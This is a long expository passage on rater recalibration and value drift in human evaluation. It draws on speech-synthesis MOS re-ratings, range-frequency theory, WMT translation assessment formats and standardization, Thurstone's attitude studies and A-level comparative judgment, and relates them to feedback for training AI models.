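Improving models could cause this kind of crowding. If nearly every answer clears nearly every rater's threshold, the scores barely distinguish the best answers from the rest. Raters who become stricter as the answers improve keep their thresholds within the range of the answers' quality. Their June scores are therefore better for ranking the June answers, but a developer can no longer compare those scores directly with January's.

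## Whether ratings fall as outputs improve

Speech synthesis, in which a computer reads text aloud, is a good field for checking whether raters become stricter as outputs improve, because researchers have kept recordings of old systems and can play them to new listeners. The field also has a standard test in which listeners hear one recording at a time and score it from 1 to 5, usually for naturalness or quality. A system's mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of its ratings.

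Published scores for the same system can fall over time. Tacotron 2 had a MOS of 4.53 in the 2018 paper that introduced it, which described its quality as close to human speech. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, point out that later studies reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. They warn that these figures aren't really comparable, since the tests differed in their listeners, sentences, training data and rating scale steps. Still, scores would fall like this if listeners judged each system against the others in the test and the others kept improving.

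### Replaying the Blizzard Challenge

In the Blizzard Challenge, which began in 2005, research teams build synthetic voices from the same recordings, and the organizers run one large listening test on all the entries. In *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*, King and Karaiskos warn against reading the scores as absolute, because listeners fit the five-point scale to the range of speech they hear. Each system's score therefore depends on the other speech in the test. For this reason, the organizers kept the results of a team that asked to withdraw after the listening test. They also included three systems from earlier years as benchmarks. They thought a new system's rank relative to the benchmarks might be comparable from year to year, but they advised against comparing the scores themselves.

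In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate three of the best systems from the 2013 challenge, each representing an older technology, alongside four modern systems based on neural networks. The old systems scored a full point lower on the 1-to-5 scale than they had in 2013. Their order stayed the same, although Cooper and Yamagishi note that the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

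The new test differed from the old one in several ways, any of which could have lowered the scores. In the nine years between the tests, the public had heard better synthetic voices. The new test also included four better systems. It left out the weaker entries from 2013, so systems that had once been near the top were now at the bottom.

The same researchers tried to separate these explanations in *The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation* (2024). Its four experiments addressed questions that Edlund, Le Maguer and colleagues list in *Task and Situation-Aware Evaluation of Speech and Speech Synthesis*: whether a system's MOS is stable over time, how weaker systems affect the scores of better ones, how modern systems affect the scores of old ones, and how modern systems score when listeners hear them without the old ones.

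To test the effect of time, the researchers repeated a 2013 listening test without adding modern systems. The scores hardly changed, though the small differences altered some conclusions about mid-ranked systems. Changing the mix of systems had a larger effect. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from the Irish research centre where two of the researchers worked, describes the MOS as sensitive to the presence of both better and worse systems.

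The full-point drop therefore looks like a context effect. If years of hearing better voices had permanently raised people's standards, the old systems should have scored much lower even in the repeated test. However, a listening test may be a poor way to detect a lasting change in standards. Listeners who base their scale on the recordings in the test will give the same recordings similar scores, whatever they have heard outside it.

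### When scores move but rankings hold

In 2021, Cooper and Yamagishi published a much larger re-rating. They collected recordings from 187 sources, mostly entries in past speech synthesis and voice conversion challenges, along with some natural speech. In a single test, 304 listeners rated the recordings. Within each past challenge, the systems' new scores correlated strongly with their original ones.

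This is compatible with the full-point drop, because lowering every system's score equally doesn't change the correlation. If three systems scored 4, 3.5 and 3 in the original challenge and 3, 2.5 and 2 in the new test, the correlation would be perfect even though each had lost a point. A strong correlation is better evidence against reweighting, which should have let some systems overtake others. It can't rule out smaller changes, since a few reversals between closely matched systems would barely affect the correlation across a whole challenge.

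### Narrowing the range

In a 2023 study, Cooper and Yamagishi examined range-equalizing bias, listeners' tendency to spread their ratings over the whole scale however good or bad the recordings are. They started with the 187 sources and repeatedly removed about the worse half. Each listener took part in only one of the four new tests and heard roughly the same number of recordings.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest drop in MOS from the original test | Significant differences among the top 11 |
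|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 304 | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 25 |

In the original test, no recording from the top 11 systems received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The score of the lowest-ranked one fell by 1.28 points, although it had beaten more than 170 other systems in the first test. But listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they weren't using the scale purely to rank what they heard. They seem to have kept some general idea of what good speech sounds like.

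The size of these drops is hard to interpret. The original listeners were Japanese and the new ones were native English speakers, and the researchers didn't repeat the full test of 187 systems with the new listeners. They also chose the systems by their original scores. Some of those scores must have been high partly by luck, and systems with lucky scores tend to score lower in a second test.

One system, an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, allows a cleaner comparison. It lost 0.89 points in the test with 23 systems and 1.28 in the test with 11. Native English speakers rated it both times, and any luck in its original score affects both figures equally. The narrower range therefore probably explains the extra 0.39 points, which is much less than the full 1.28-point drop. This estimate also comes from only one system, which happened to finish last in the smallest test.

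The narrow tests made the ratings more informative about the best systems. In the smallest test, listeners reliably distinguished 25 of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems, compared with only two in the original test. The ranking of the 11 also changed considerably, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the two tests. But the order changed only in pairs that listeners hadn't reliably distinguished in the original test, so noise in the original ranking could explain the changes without any change in what listeners valued.

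### How the batch sets the scale

Parducci's theory of category ratings, known as range-frequency theory, predicts how much a batch of items should affect the rating of any one of them. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, gives the formula as

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range, with the worst item at 0 and the best at 1. F is the item's percentile rank as a proportion, so an item that beats a quarter of the others has an F of about 0.25. The weight w, also between 0 and 1, determines how much R counts relative to F. Multiplying J by 4 and adding 1 converts it to a score on a five-point scale.

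Suppose an output has a quality of 60 and the rest of its batch runs from 20 to 80. It is 40 points above the bottom of a 60-point range, so R is 40/60, or 0.67. If the score depended only on R, it would be 1 + 4 × 0.67, or 3.67. Now suppose a better model extends the top of the batch to 100. The same output is still 40 points above the bottom, but the range is now 80 points, so R falls to 0.5 and the score falls to 3.0.

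The rank can lower the score further. If three quarters of the new batch is better than this output, F is 0.25. With w at 0.5, J is 0.375, halfway between 0.5 and 0.25, and the score is 2.5. Removing weak outputs also lowers the score. In a batch that runs from 50 to 100, R is 10/50, and the score based on range alone would be 1.8.

This helps to explain the Blizzard re-run. The listening tests include recordings of a human speaker, and even the modern systems sounded less natural than those. So the modern systems probably didn't extend the top of the range. According to the theory, they lowered the old systems' scores by pushing the old systems down the ranking, and the absence of some 2013 entries also lowered those scores by raising the bottom of the range.

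Parducci also derives the average rating of a whole batch:

average J = 0.5 + w × (average quality − midpoint of the range) / range

A developer can improve a model and see its average rating stay the same or fall. If a new model improves every answer by 20 points, the average quality and the midpoint of the range both rise by 20 and the range's width stays the same, so the average rating doesn't change. If the new model improves only its best answers, the midpoint can rise by more than the average quality does, and the average rating then falls even though no answer got worse.

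Parducci tested this formula by having people win small sums of money by turning over cards and rate their satisfaction with each win from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly the larger amounts. The other group won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly the smaller amounts. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With w set to 0.5, the formula predicts 4.5 and 3.5. Parducci then calculated that if half of the first group's 21-cent wins became 30-cent wins, the group's average rating would fall from 4.5 to 4.0, even though it would win more money.

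He also compiled ten comparisons from published experiments on qualities such as the size of squares, the sweetness of drinks and the pleasantness of faces. In all ten, people rated an item near the middle of the range lower when most of the other items were high. The difference was 11% to 42% of the scale, or about 0.4 to 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The full-point drop in the Blizzard re-run is within that interval.

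If the batch includes only what a rater sees in one session, the theory can't account for the general idea of good speech that Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners seem to have kept. It is more plausible that the batch also includes items people remember from outside the session, as in Helson's adaptation-level theory. Someone who has rated chatbot answers every working day for six months remembers many answers from better and better models, while a volunteer in a listening test has far fewer such memories.

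People can set up a scale quickly. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) asked 27 people to sort whole numbers, shown one at a time, into five ordered categories. Each person sorted nine sets of 30 numbers, which differed in range and distribution. The average number in each category was generally much the same after five numbers as after all 30. The task was easier than rating speech or chatbot answers, because the screen displayed each category's running average and the researchers announced every new set. But if rating works similarly, the first few answers in a session could largely determine what a rater counts as a 3 or a 4. A developer who showed the best answers first would get lower scores for the rest.

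Context may also change how raters perceive items, not just the thresholds they use to rate them. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes an experiment in which people judged how similar colours were, without putting them into categories. Their judgments when 90% of the colours came from one category differed from those when the mix was even. The surrounding colours had apparently affected how people perceived each colour, as well as which label they would give it. Such an effect would matter for pairwise comparisons only if it changed how raters ranked the outputs.

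### What speech researchers now do

Few people in the field still defend the MOS as an absolute measure. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) state in their guidelines for reviewers, *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, that scores from separate listening tests can't be meaningfully compared. They advise anyone who wants to show that a new system beats an old one to play both to the same listeners instead of quoting the old system's published score.

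Bailly, André and colleagues report in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* that in recent tests with isolated sentences, listeners' ratings no longer distinguish the best synthetic speech from human recordings. Closer comparisons of the same sentence from different systems still reveal weaknesses. Range-equalizing bias evidently has limits, since listeners can spread out their ratings only if the recordings sound different to them when they hear each one alone. A system's average rating could therefore stop rising because listeners have become stricter or because they can no longer hear the improvements, and a developer couldn't tell which from the average alone.

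### Human teachers and learning agents

In speech synthesis, a listener's ratings usually don't affect the system during the test. When people train an agent by rewarding and punishing it, their feedback is supposed to change its behaviour, and they watch it improve. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether these teachers judge an action on its own merits or in light of how the agent has been behaving. They call the second kind of feedback policy-dependent, because an agent's policy is its current way of choosing actions.

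In one experiment, people taught a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. On the third attempt it always took the same mediocre route, but on the first two it did badly for some teachers, took the mediocre route for others, and did well for the rest. Teachers gave the most favourable feedback on the start of the third attempt if the dog had previously done badly, and the least favourable if it had done well.

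MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage, which reinforcement learning researchers already use:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. If an action is worth 60 and the agent's usual behaviour is worth 50, the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is 10 and the teacher praises the action. Once the agent's usual behaviour is worth 70, the same action has an advantage of −10 and the teacher reprimands it. Praise for a good action also fades as the action becomes routine.

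A reward model that treated this kind of feedback as a fixed score would be inaccurate, but COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, is designed to use it. COACH treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to update the agent directly, so it is appropriate for a teacher's expectations to rise as the agent improves.

The experiment with the dog doesn't show lasting recalibration, because each teacher saw only three attempts in one sitting. The speech experiments can't show whether an individual's standards rise permanently, because they compared different groups of listeners. A direct test would follow the same raters for months while they judged improving chatbots, then give them one of their old batches without any new answers. Only scores that stayed low after the raters had settled into the batch would point to recalibration.

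## Whether ratings can be corrected for a moving standard

Machine translation researchers have tried both formats on a large scale. Since 2006, research groups have entered systems in the annual evaluation at WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation. The systems all translate the same texts, and people judge the results. The organizers have changed the format of these judgments several times:

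| Years | What raters did |
|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Scored fluency and adequacy from 1 to 5 |
| 2008–2016 | Ranked five translations of the same text |
| 2017–2021 | Scored one translation at a time from 0 to 100 |
| 2022–2023 | Did the same, often with written descriptions beside some scores |
| 2024–2025 | Marked the errors, then gave a score from 0 to 100 |
| 2026 | Did this for several translations side by side |

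The five-point scales for fluency (how well a translation reads) and adequacy (how much of the original meaning it keeps) lasted only two years. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) reports that raters in 2007 had little guidance. Some invented rules of thumb, and others used the scale to rank the translations in front of them. Raters using the scales agreed with one another less than raters who explicitly ranked translations, and scoring took a lot of time, so the organizers switched to rankings.

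Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) objected in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* that rankings don't show how far ahead the winner is or whether the field has advanced since earlier years. A system could also rank higher by luck if raters happened to see its translations next to poor ones.

In 2016 the organizers tried a format called direct assessment alongside the rankings. Raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing other systems' translations of the same sentence. The results of the two formats were closely correlated, and direct assessment became the official format in 2017. The organizers have kept the 0 to 100 scale since then, although raters now use it differently.

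### Five years of progress, rated in one campaign

Graham and colleagues wanted to measure how much the best systems had improved between 2007 and 2012. They couldn't compare the official results, because raters had used five-point scales in 2007 and rankings in 2012. So they had people re-rate the best system's translations from each year in seven language pairs.

Close to a thousand workers on Mechanical Turk saw one translation at a time and moved a slider to show how far they agreed with a statement about it. The fluency statement was that the text was written fluently in the target language. The adequacy statement was that the text expressed the meaning of a human translation on the same screen. The workers didn't see the original, so they needed to know only the target language.

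Each task contained 100 translations. Ten were copies that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by deleting a phrase. Nearly half the workers didn't reliably score the damaged copies lower, so the researchers discarded their ratings. Ten other translations were exact repeats, and about 99% of the remaining workers showed no significant difference between their average scores for the originals and the repeats. This is good evidence that these workers were consistent within a task, but a task took only about half an hour.

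WMT uses new texts every year, so the two winning systems had translated different ones. If the 2012 texts were harder, a better system could have earned a lower score. To measure the difficulty, the researchers had a single current system translate both sets. These are the averages over the seven language pairs:

| | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2007 system, 2007 texts | 53.5 | 54.0 |
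| Best 2012 system, 2012 texts | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Raw gain | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Current system, 2007 texts | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Current system, 2012 texts | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| Correction for difficulty | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Corrected gain | 10.4 | 10.3 |

The current system did worse on the 2012 texts than on the 2007 texts, so Graham and colleagues concluded that the 2012 texts were harder and added the difference to the raw gain. Comparing each year's winner with the current system on the same texts gives the same result. The best system was 10.6 points behind the current system in fluency in 2007 and 0.2 points behind in 2012.

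The correction accounts for more than half of the corrected gain in fluency and most of the gain in adequacy. In Spanish-to-English translation, it accounts for all of both gains. The two winners had identical raw fluency scores and the raw adequacy score fell by 3.3 points, but the corrected scores rose by 9.2 points for fluency and 7.8 for adequacy.

The correction assumes that harder texts lower the old systems' scores by as many points as they lower the current system's, which can only be roughly true. It also gave an odd result for English-to-German, where the current system's translations were more fluent on the 2012 texts. The correction was therefore negative and cancelled the whole raw gain of 1.8 points. Graham and colleagues point out that a translation can be fluent and still get the meaning wrong, and they advise against using fluency scores alone.

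Czech-to-English had the largest corrected gains, at 22.1 points for fluency and 20.6 for adequacy, and these may be too large. On BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, the current system scored 52.3 on the 2007 texts and 25.0 on the 2012 texts, whereas the two winners scored 25.1 and 22.4. Graham and colleagues attribute the current system's drop to harder texts. The system may also have been trained on the 2007 texts or something close to them, which would have made those texts look easier than they were and inflated the correction.

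Raters did not have to keep the same standard for five years, because each task mixed translations from both winners and the current system in roughly equal numbers. The same person judged old and new work in one sitting, so any severity in their ratings cancelled out. The old translations were in effect reference outputs. The size of the gain still depends on the mix of translations in the tasks, because range-equalizing bias could have stretched or shrunk the gap if that mix had been different.

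Pairwise comparisons would have been awkward for this study because raters can't sensibly choose between translations of two different sentences. The researchers could have paired each winner with the current system on the same texts and linked the results, but that wouldn't have shown that the best systems of 2012 still averaged less than 60 out of 100.

### Standardizing each rater's scores

Judging old outputs again costs money, and a developer may prefer to correct the scores already collected. The usual way is to standardize them, which means subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation:

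z = (x − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose a lenient rater averages 70 and a strict one averages 50, both with a standard deviation of 20. When standardized, an 80 from the lenient rater and a 60 from the strict one both become 0.5. This is reasonable if the two have judged the same translations, because the difference between their averages must then come from the raters.

WMT's raters mostly judge different translations, however. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, points out that a rater with a high average may be lenient or may have received better translations, and the scores alone can't show which. Knowles illustrates this with batches of four scores, each of which includes a 50:

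| Scores in the batch | Average | Standardized value of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 50 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 37.5 | +0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | 62.5 | −0.39 |

A strict or lenient rater could produce these differences. So could a rater with a constant standard whose second batch happened to contain a damaged translation and whose third a human one. In the second case, standardizing changes a translation's score because of what else was in the batch.

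The same thing happens when outputs improve. Suppose a rater's standard stays fixed while a chatbot gets better, and the average score rises from 50 in January to 70 in June. If the developer standardizes each month separately, both months average 0 and the progress disappears. If the rater also becomes 20 points stricter, June's raw average is 50, and both months again average 0 after standardizing. Standardizing removes the change in severity, but it also removes the real change in quality, so the developer can't tell the two cases apart. The rating becomes a relative judgment that shows only an answer's position among answers from the same month.

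The developer could instead calculate one average and one standard deviation from all the rater's scores in both months. This would preserve the progress in the first case. But in the second case the June answers would still look no better than January's, because the scores would still reflect the rater's greater strictness. Standardizing over a longer period can correct for one rater being stricter than another, but not for a rater becoming stricter during that period.

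Graham and colleagues avoided the problem because each of their tasks contained about the same mix of systems. Their standardized gains were 0.34 standard deviations for fluency and 0.32 for adequacy, and the raw gains were also similar to each other.

### Removing a system from the results

Until 2018, WMT's raters scored sentences in random order, and almost every batch of about 100 included some from every system. In 2019 the organizers also began to show raters the sentences of a document in order, because some errors are visible only in context. A single system had translated each document, and documents often had more than ten sentences, so when ten or more systems competed, a batch often didn't have room for all of them.

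Knowles tested how this affected the results by recalculating the 2018 to 2020 rankings with some scores left out. If standardizing corrected only for differences between raters, removing one system shouldn't affect the order of the others. The table gives the number of rankings that changed, counting each language pair in each year as one ranking. A "group" is a set of systems that the official method treats as not clearly different.

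| Removed | Order changed, separate sentences | Order changed, documents | Groups changed, separate sentences | Groups changed, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |

The uneven batches explain the difference. A system that often shares a batch with human translations has its scores measured against a higher average than a system that is usually batched with weak competitors. Direct assessment was supposed to remove this advantage, which had been a criticism of rankings.

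Knowles counted every change, and many were small, such as two close systems swapping places. Removing a system also leaves less data, which can change a ranking by itself. To check this, Knowles kept the human translations and divided their scores by numbers from 1.25 to 10 to simulate worse translators. The rankings with documents again changed more often. In Chinese-to-English translation in 2020, a system called VolcTrans had officially beaten every other system by a significant margin. As the scores of the human translations fell, it lost that clear lead and began to drop down the ranking.

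These simulations probably understate the effect of changing the competition, because Knowles recalculated scores that raters had already given. Raters who had never seen the human translations might have used the 0 to 100 scale differently.

### A shared set of translations

One remedy Knowles suggested is a calibration set, a batch that every rater scores in addition to their other work. The organizers tried this in 2022 with up to 100 segments, mostly single sentences, in each of six language pairs. If a developer calculates each rater's average and standard deviation from the calibration set alone, differences in the quality of the other batches can't affect those figures.

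Knowles and Lo analysed these scores and found some differences between raters that standardizing can't correct. Among the English-to-Japanese raters, one never gave a score below 52, although most of the others gave some below 25. Standardizing can correct that kind of difference by shifting and stretching the scores. But another rater gave almost only scores close to the marks on the slider, with 53 between 98 and 100 and 31 between 66 and 69. In the most extreme case, a rater gave every translation a score from 83 to 87. Stretching those five values over a wider range won't add distinctions that the rater didn't make.

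The raters also disagreed about the order. For English-to-Japanese, the rank correlation between two raters' scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of 0.25. Some of this disagreement is noise and some may come from raters who care about different things, and subtracting an average helps with neither.

A calibration set measures how strict raters are when they score it. If they score it only in January, it can't be used to detect that they have become stricter by June, so a developer worried about drift would have to repeat it. In English-to-Japanese, the median rater scored 800 other segments, so a single round of 100 calibration segments took up about a ninth of that rater's work. If raters stayed for months, each round would take up a smaller share of their work.

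### Scoring translations side by side

Another approach is to make the scale itself harder to move. In 2024 WMT adopted a format in which raters mark each error as minor or major before they give a score. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced the format, argues that the scores are more reliable because raters have just looked for the errors. WMT (2026) announced a contrastive version for 2026, in which raters see several systems' translations of the same text on one screen and score each one.

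*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that ties scores to the work a translation still needs. For example, a score of 65 to 80 means the translation needs only light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision. Raters who keep to those descriptions have a standard that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. In a small trial with one translation per screen, the new descriptions, a tutorial and a scale in steps of five reduced the average disagreement between two raters from 15.9 points to 13.4.

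In a larger experiment, professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and a human. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average disagreement fell from 20.0 points to 17.0. A strong translation did lower its neighbours' scores, but only by about half a point on average.

The scores themselves depended on how many translations were on the screen. All ten sources of translations scored higher when shown with others than when shown alone. Their overall average was 72.9 with one translation per screen, 79.7 with two and 76.9 with three. The order of the sources hardly changed, so the format is suitable for ranking systems. But a developer who switched from one translation per screen to two in the middle of a year could mistake the rise of nearly seven points for an improvement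 in the translations.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested side-by-side judgment with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a more detailed method. MQM raters mark every error with its type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score, so raters don't choose the score themselves. Raters can still become stricter, because they decide what counts as an error and which errors are major.

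The study compared ordinary MQM, MQM with two translations side by side, and a simple choice of the better translation without error marking. The choice included options for "much better" and "about the same". Three professional translators judged each pair in all three formats. Song and colleagues then measured how far the three agreed on which translation was better, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

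| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| MQM, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choice of the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Agreement was low in every format, partly because the researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality. The simple choice produced barely more agreement than ordinary MQM. Marking errors side by side produced the most, but its lead was clear only in English-to-German. Song and colleagues suggest that raters who have to point to the errors find it easier to weigh accuracy against style. They acknowledge that side-by-side judgment didn't significantly increase agreement among these experts.

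Rating translations side by side made a much bigger difference to how consistently each translator marked errors. When two translations contained the same error, translators working in ordinary MQM marked the same words in both only 27% of the time for Chinese-to-English and 45% for English-to-German. Side by side, the figures were 68% and 79%. The scores didn't seem to depend much on which other translation was shown. GPT-4's German translations got nearly the same standardized score beside two different competitors, −0.29 and −0.31.

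Consistency also improved between translations that had never appeared side by side, from 27% to 47% for Chinese-to-English and from 46% to 64% for English-to-German. Song and colleagues think that rating translations side by side may have sharpened the translators' general sense of what to mark. But the translators made the ordinary MQM judgments in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, and they worked on other projects in between. Another year of practice, or a change in what they counted as an error, could have produced some of the improvement.

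## Whether comparisons hold still when raters' values change

The argument for comparisons assumes that a rater who becomes stricter still ranks the outputs in the same order. A rater who starts to care about different things may not. Suppose a rater looks only at accuracy and style, each measured from 0 to 1, and an answer's latent quality is a weighted average of the two:

latent quality = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × style

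Answer A has an accuracy of 0.9 and a style of 0.3. Answer B has an accuracy of 0.6 and a style of 0.8. A rater gives accuracy a weight of w and style a weight of 1 − w. When w is 0.5, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.70, so the rater prefers B. If the rater later raises w to 0.8, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.64, so the rater prefers A, although neither answer has changed. The preference reverses when w passes 0.625.

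Real raters are inconsistent, so each impression in the table includes random variation with a spread of 0.1. The rater also has a threshold for calling an answer "good".

| Weights (accuracy, style) | Threshold for "good" | A rated good | B rated good | Comparisons that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65 | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 7% | 31% | 76% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.65 | 90% | 46% | 16% |

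Recalibration, shown in the second row, lowers both answers' ratings but leaves B's win rate at 76%. Reweighting, shown in the third, cuts it to 16%. If a developer pooled equal numbers of comparisons from before and after the reweighting, B would win 46% of them. A reward model trained on that data would score the answers as almost equally good, which the rater didn't think at either time.

Reweighting can reverse a preference only if each answer is better than the other in some respect. If B were both more accurate and better written, it would have the higher latent quality whatever the weights. So raters should still prefer a new model that improves on the old one in every way, though its margin may change.

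Chains of comparisons are more fragile. Suppose A is a typical answer from a developer's June model, B is one from the March model, and the January model's answers score 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for style. In March, raters who weight the two properties equally put the March answer 0.10 ahead of the January answer. In June, raters who weight accuracy at 0.8 put the June answer 0.14 ahead of the March answer. Adding these leads puts the June answer 0.24 ahead of the January answer, which implies that it would win about 96% of comparisons. But if raters compared the June and January answers directly, those who weight the properties equally would see no difference, and those who favor accuracy would pick the June answer only 66% of the time.

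### Repeating the same comparisons

Thurstone measured a real change of this kind around 1930. *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes* describes his experiment with 240 schoolchildren in a small Illinois town. The children saw all 78 pairs of 13 types of offender and underlined the one in each pair who deserved the harsher punishment. A week later they watched *Street of Chance*, a film about a gambler, which Thurstone had chosen because he thought it might make them more lenient. When they repeated the comparisons the next morning, they considered gambling much more serious than before, while their views of the other 12 offenses hardly changed.

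In a second town, 254 children made the comparisons before and after a film about bootlegging, and no offense moved noticeably, so repeating the task doesn't seem to change the results by itself. Thurstone also suggested that many of the children in the first town knew little about high-stakes gambling, so the film they saw may have changed their idea of what gambling was as well as how they felt about it.

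Peterson and Thurstone report in *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* that when the children in the first town made the comparisons a third time, five months later, gambling had moved only part of the way back to its original position. Elsewhere in Illinois, the film *Four Sons* had made children more favorable to Germans. When those children compared nationalities again six months later, the Germans were in the same relative position as on the day after the film.

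*Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (Stone, 2000) covers a much longer period. In 1927 Thurstone had asked 266 University of Chicago students to compare 19 crimes, and about 70 years later Stone gave the same 171 pairs to 260 college students. Stone was struck by how similar the results were. The one clear exception was bootlegging, which had seemed more serious in 1927, when Prohibition was in force. But the correlation between the two sets of scale values was only 0.51, so either set accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Values may therefore have changed a good deal, although some of the difference must come from noise and from testing different students.

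No published study appears to have asked the same people to compare the same AI answers several months apart. The closest evidence is a small part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which tested whether people prefer chatbot answers that use stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their original pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of the pairs. The figure was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". The other judgments were not necessarily all reversals, because participants could also choose "about the same".

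Few people's values change much in three days, so most of this inconsistency is probably noise. If raters agree with themselves 68% of the time after three days, then 68% agreement after six months is no evidence that their values have drifted.

In a larger experiment lasting up to two weeks, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each description covered eight features, such as number of dependent children and years on the waiting list. The researchers analyzed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favored one patient, as the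 accuracy and style example would suggest.

Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave each feature in each session. The models fitted to a person's answers agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Some people came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. Others, who used many features throughout, kept changing the weights. With only 60 answers per session, the estimates would vary somewhat even if a person's values stayed the same, but that noise alone doesn't explain why agreement fell with time.

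The researchers couldn't tell whether people who simplified their decisions had thought harder about them or had just got tired. This matters for training because a developer would want to follow changes that came from more thought and ignore those that came from tiredness. Keswani and colleagues expect that changes might be larger over longer periods. An earlier experiment on the same kind of decision, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also stopped at two weeks.

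### Judging fifty years of examinations at once

A developer can keep raters' values constant by having one group judge old and new outputs over a short period. Researchers have done this with A-levels, the exams many students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take before university. Critics had long complained that good grades in A-level mathematics meant less than they used to.

Jones, Wheadon and colleagues tested this in *Fifty years of A-level mathematics* (2016), using 66 scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012. Each script had clearly earned an A, a B or an E. The researchers retyped the questions and copied out the answers so that old typefaces and handwriting wouldn't reveal the dates. They also removed the marks and split the scripts into 546 answers to individual questions.

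Twenty doctoral students in mathematics then made 5,000 comparisons within two weeks, deciding from each pair of answers which candidate was the better mathematician. Differences in severity between judges cancel in this format, as Pollitt argued. Judges in an earlier study had guessed that it was about changing standards, which could have biased them, so Jones and colleagues recruited judges from various countries who were mostly unfamiliar with A-levels. None of these judges guessed the new study's purpose.

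The 1960s scripts did better than later scripts with the same grade. A B from 2012 roughly matched an E from the 1960s. Jones and colleagues say the same of a B from 1996, but the archive had no B scripts from that year, so they have no direct evidence for it. They found no decline between 1996 and 2012. The 2012 scripts did slightly better, though not significantly, and the test used only 24 scripts, so it could have missed a modest decline.

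The examiners' thresholds had apparently fallen, whereas AI developers worry about raters whose thresholds rise. Jones and colleagues mention that examiners may have given candidates the benefit of the doubt year after year. No More Marking, the company where Wheadon works and whose software the judges used, has suggested another cause, which is that many more students now take A-levels and a large share would have failed by the old standard.

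Question difficulty may have misled the judges. A candidate who fully answers an easy question can look better than an equally able one who gets stuck on a hard question, so the 1960s candidates might have looked better only because their questions were easier. To check, the researchers wrote 48 answers that deserved full marks, as if one perfect candidate had sat all the papers, and 18 of the judges made another 810 comparisons. A perfect answer to a harder question should look more impressive, so if the 1960s questions were easier, the perfect answers to them should have done worse.

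The perfect candidate's 1960s answers did better than those from other years, as the real candidates' answers had. This makes it unlikely that easy questions made the 1960s candidates look better than they were. However, the perfect candidate was equally good in every year, so the judges must have been responding to the questions. Some of the real candidates' lead may also have come from the questions they faced rather than how well they answered them.

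The follow-up also can't show whether the judges' values favored one period, because the same people judged both sets of answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite Cresswell's 1996 argument that there is no objective way to compare work from different periods, because what experts value changes. The judges applied present-day values to the older scripts, and mathematicians in 1964 might have ranked the same scripts differently.

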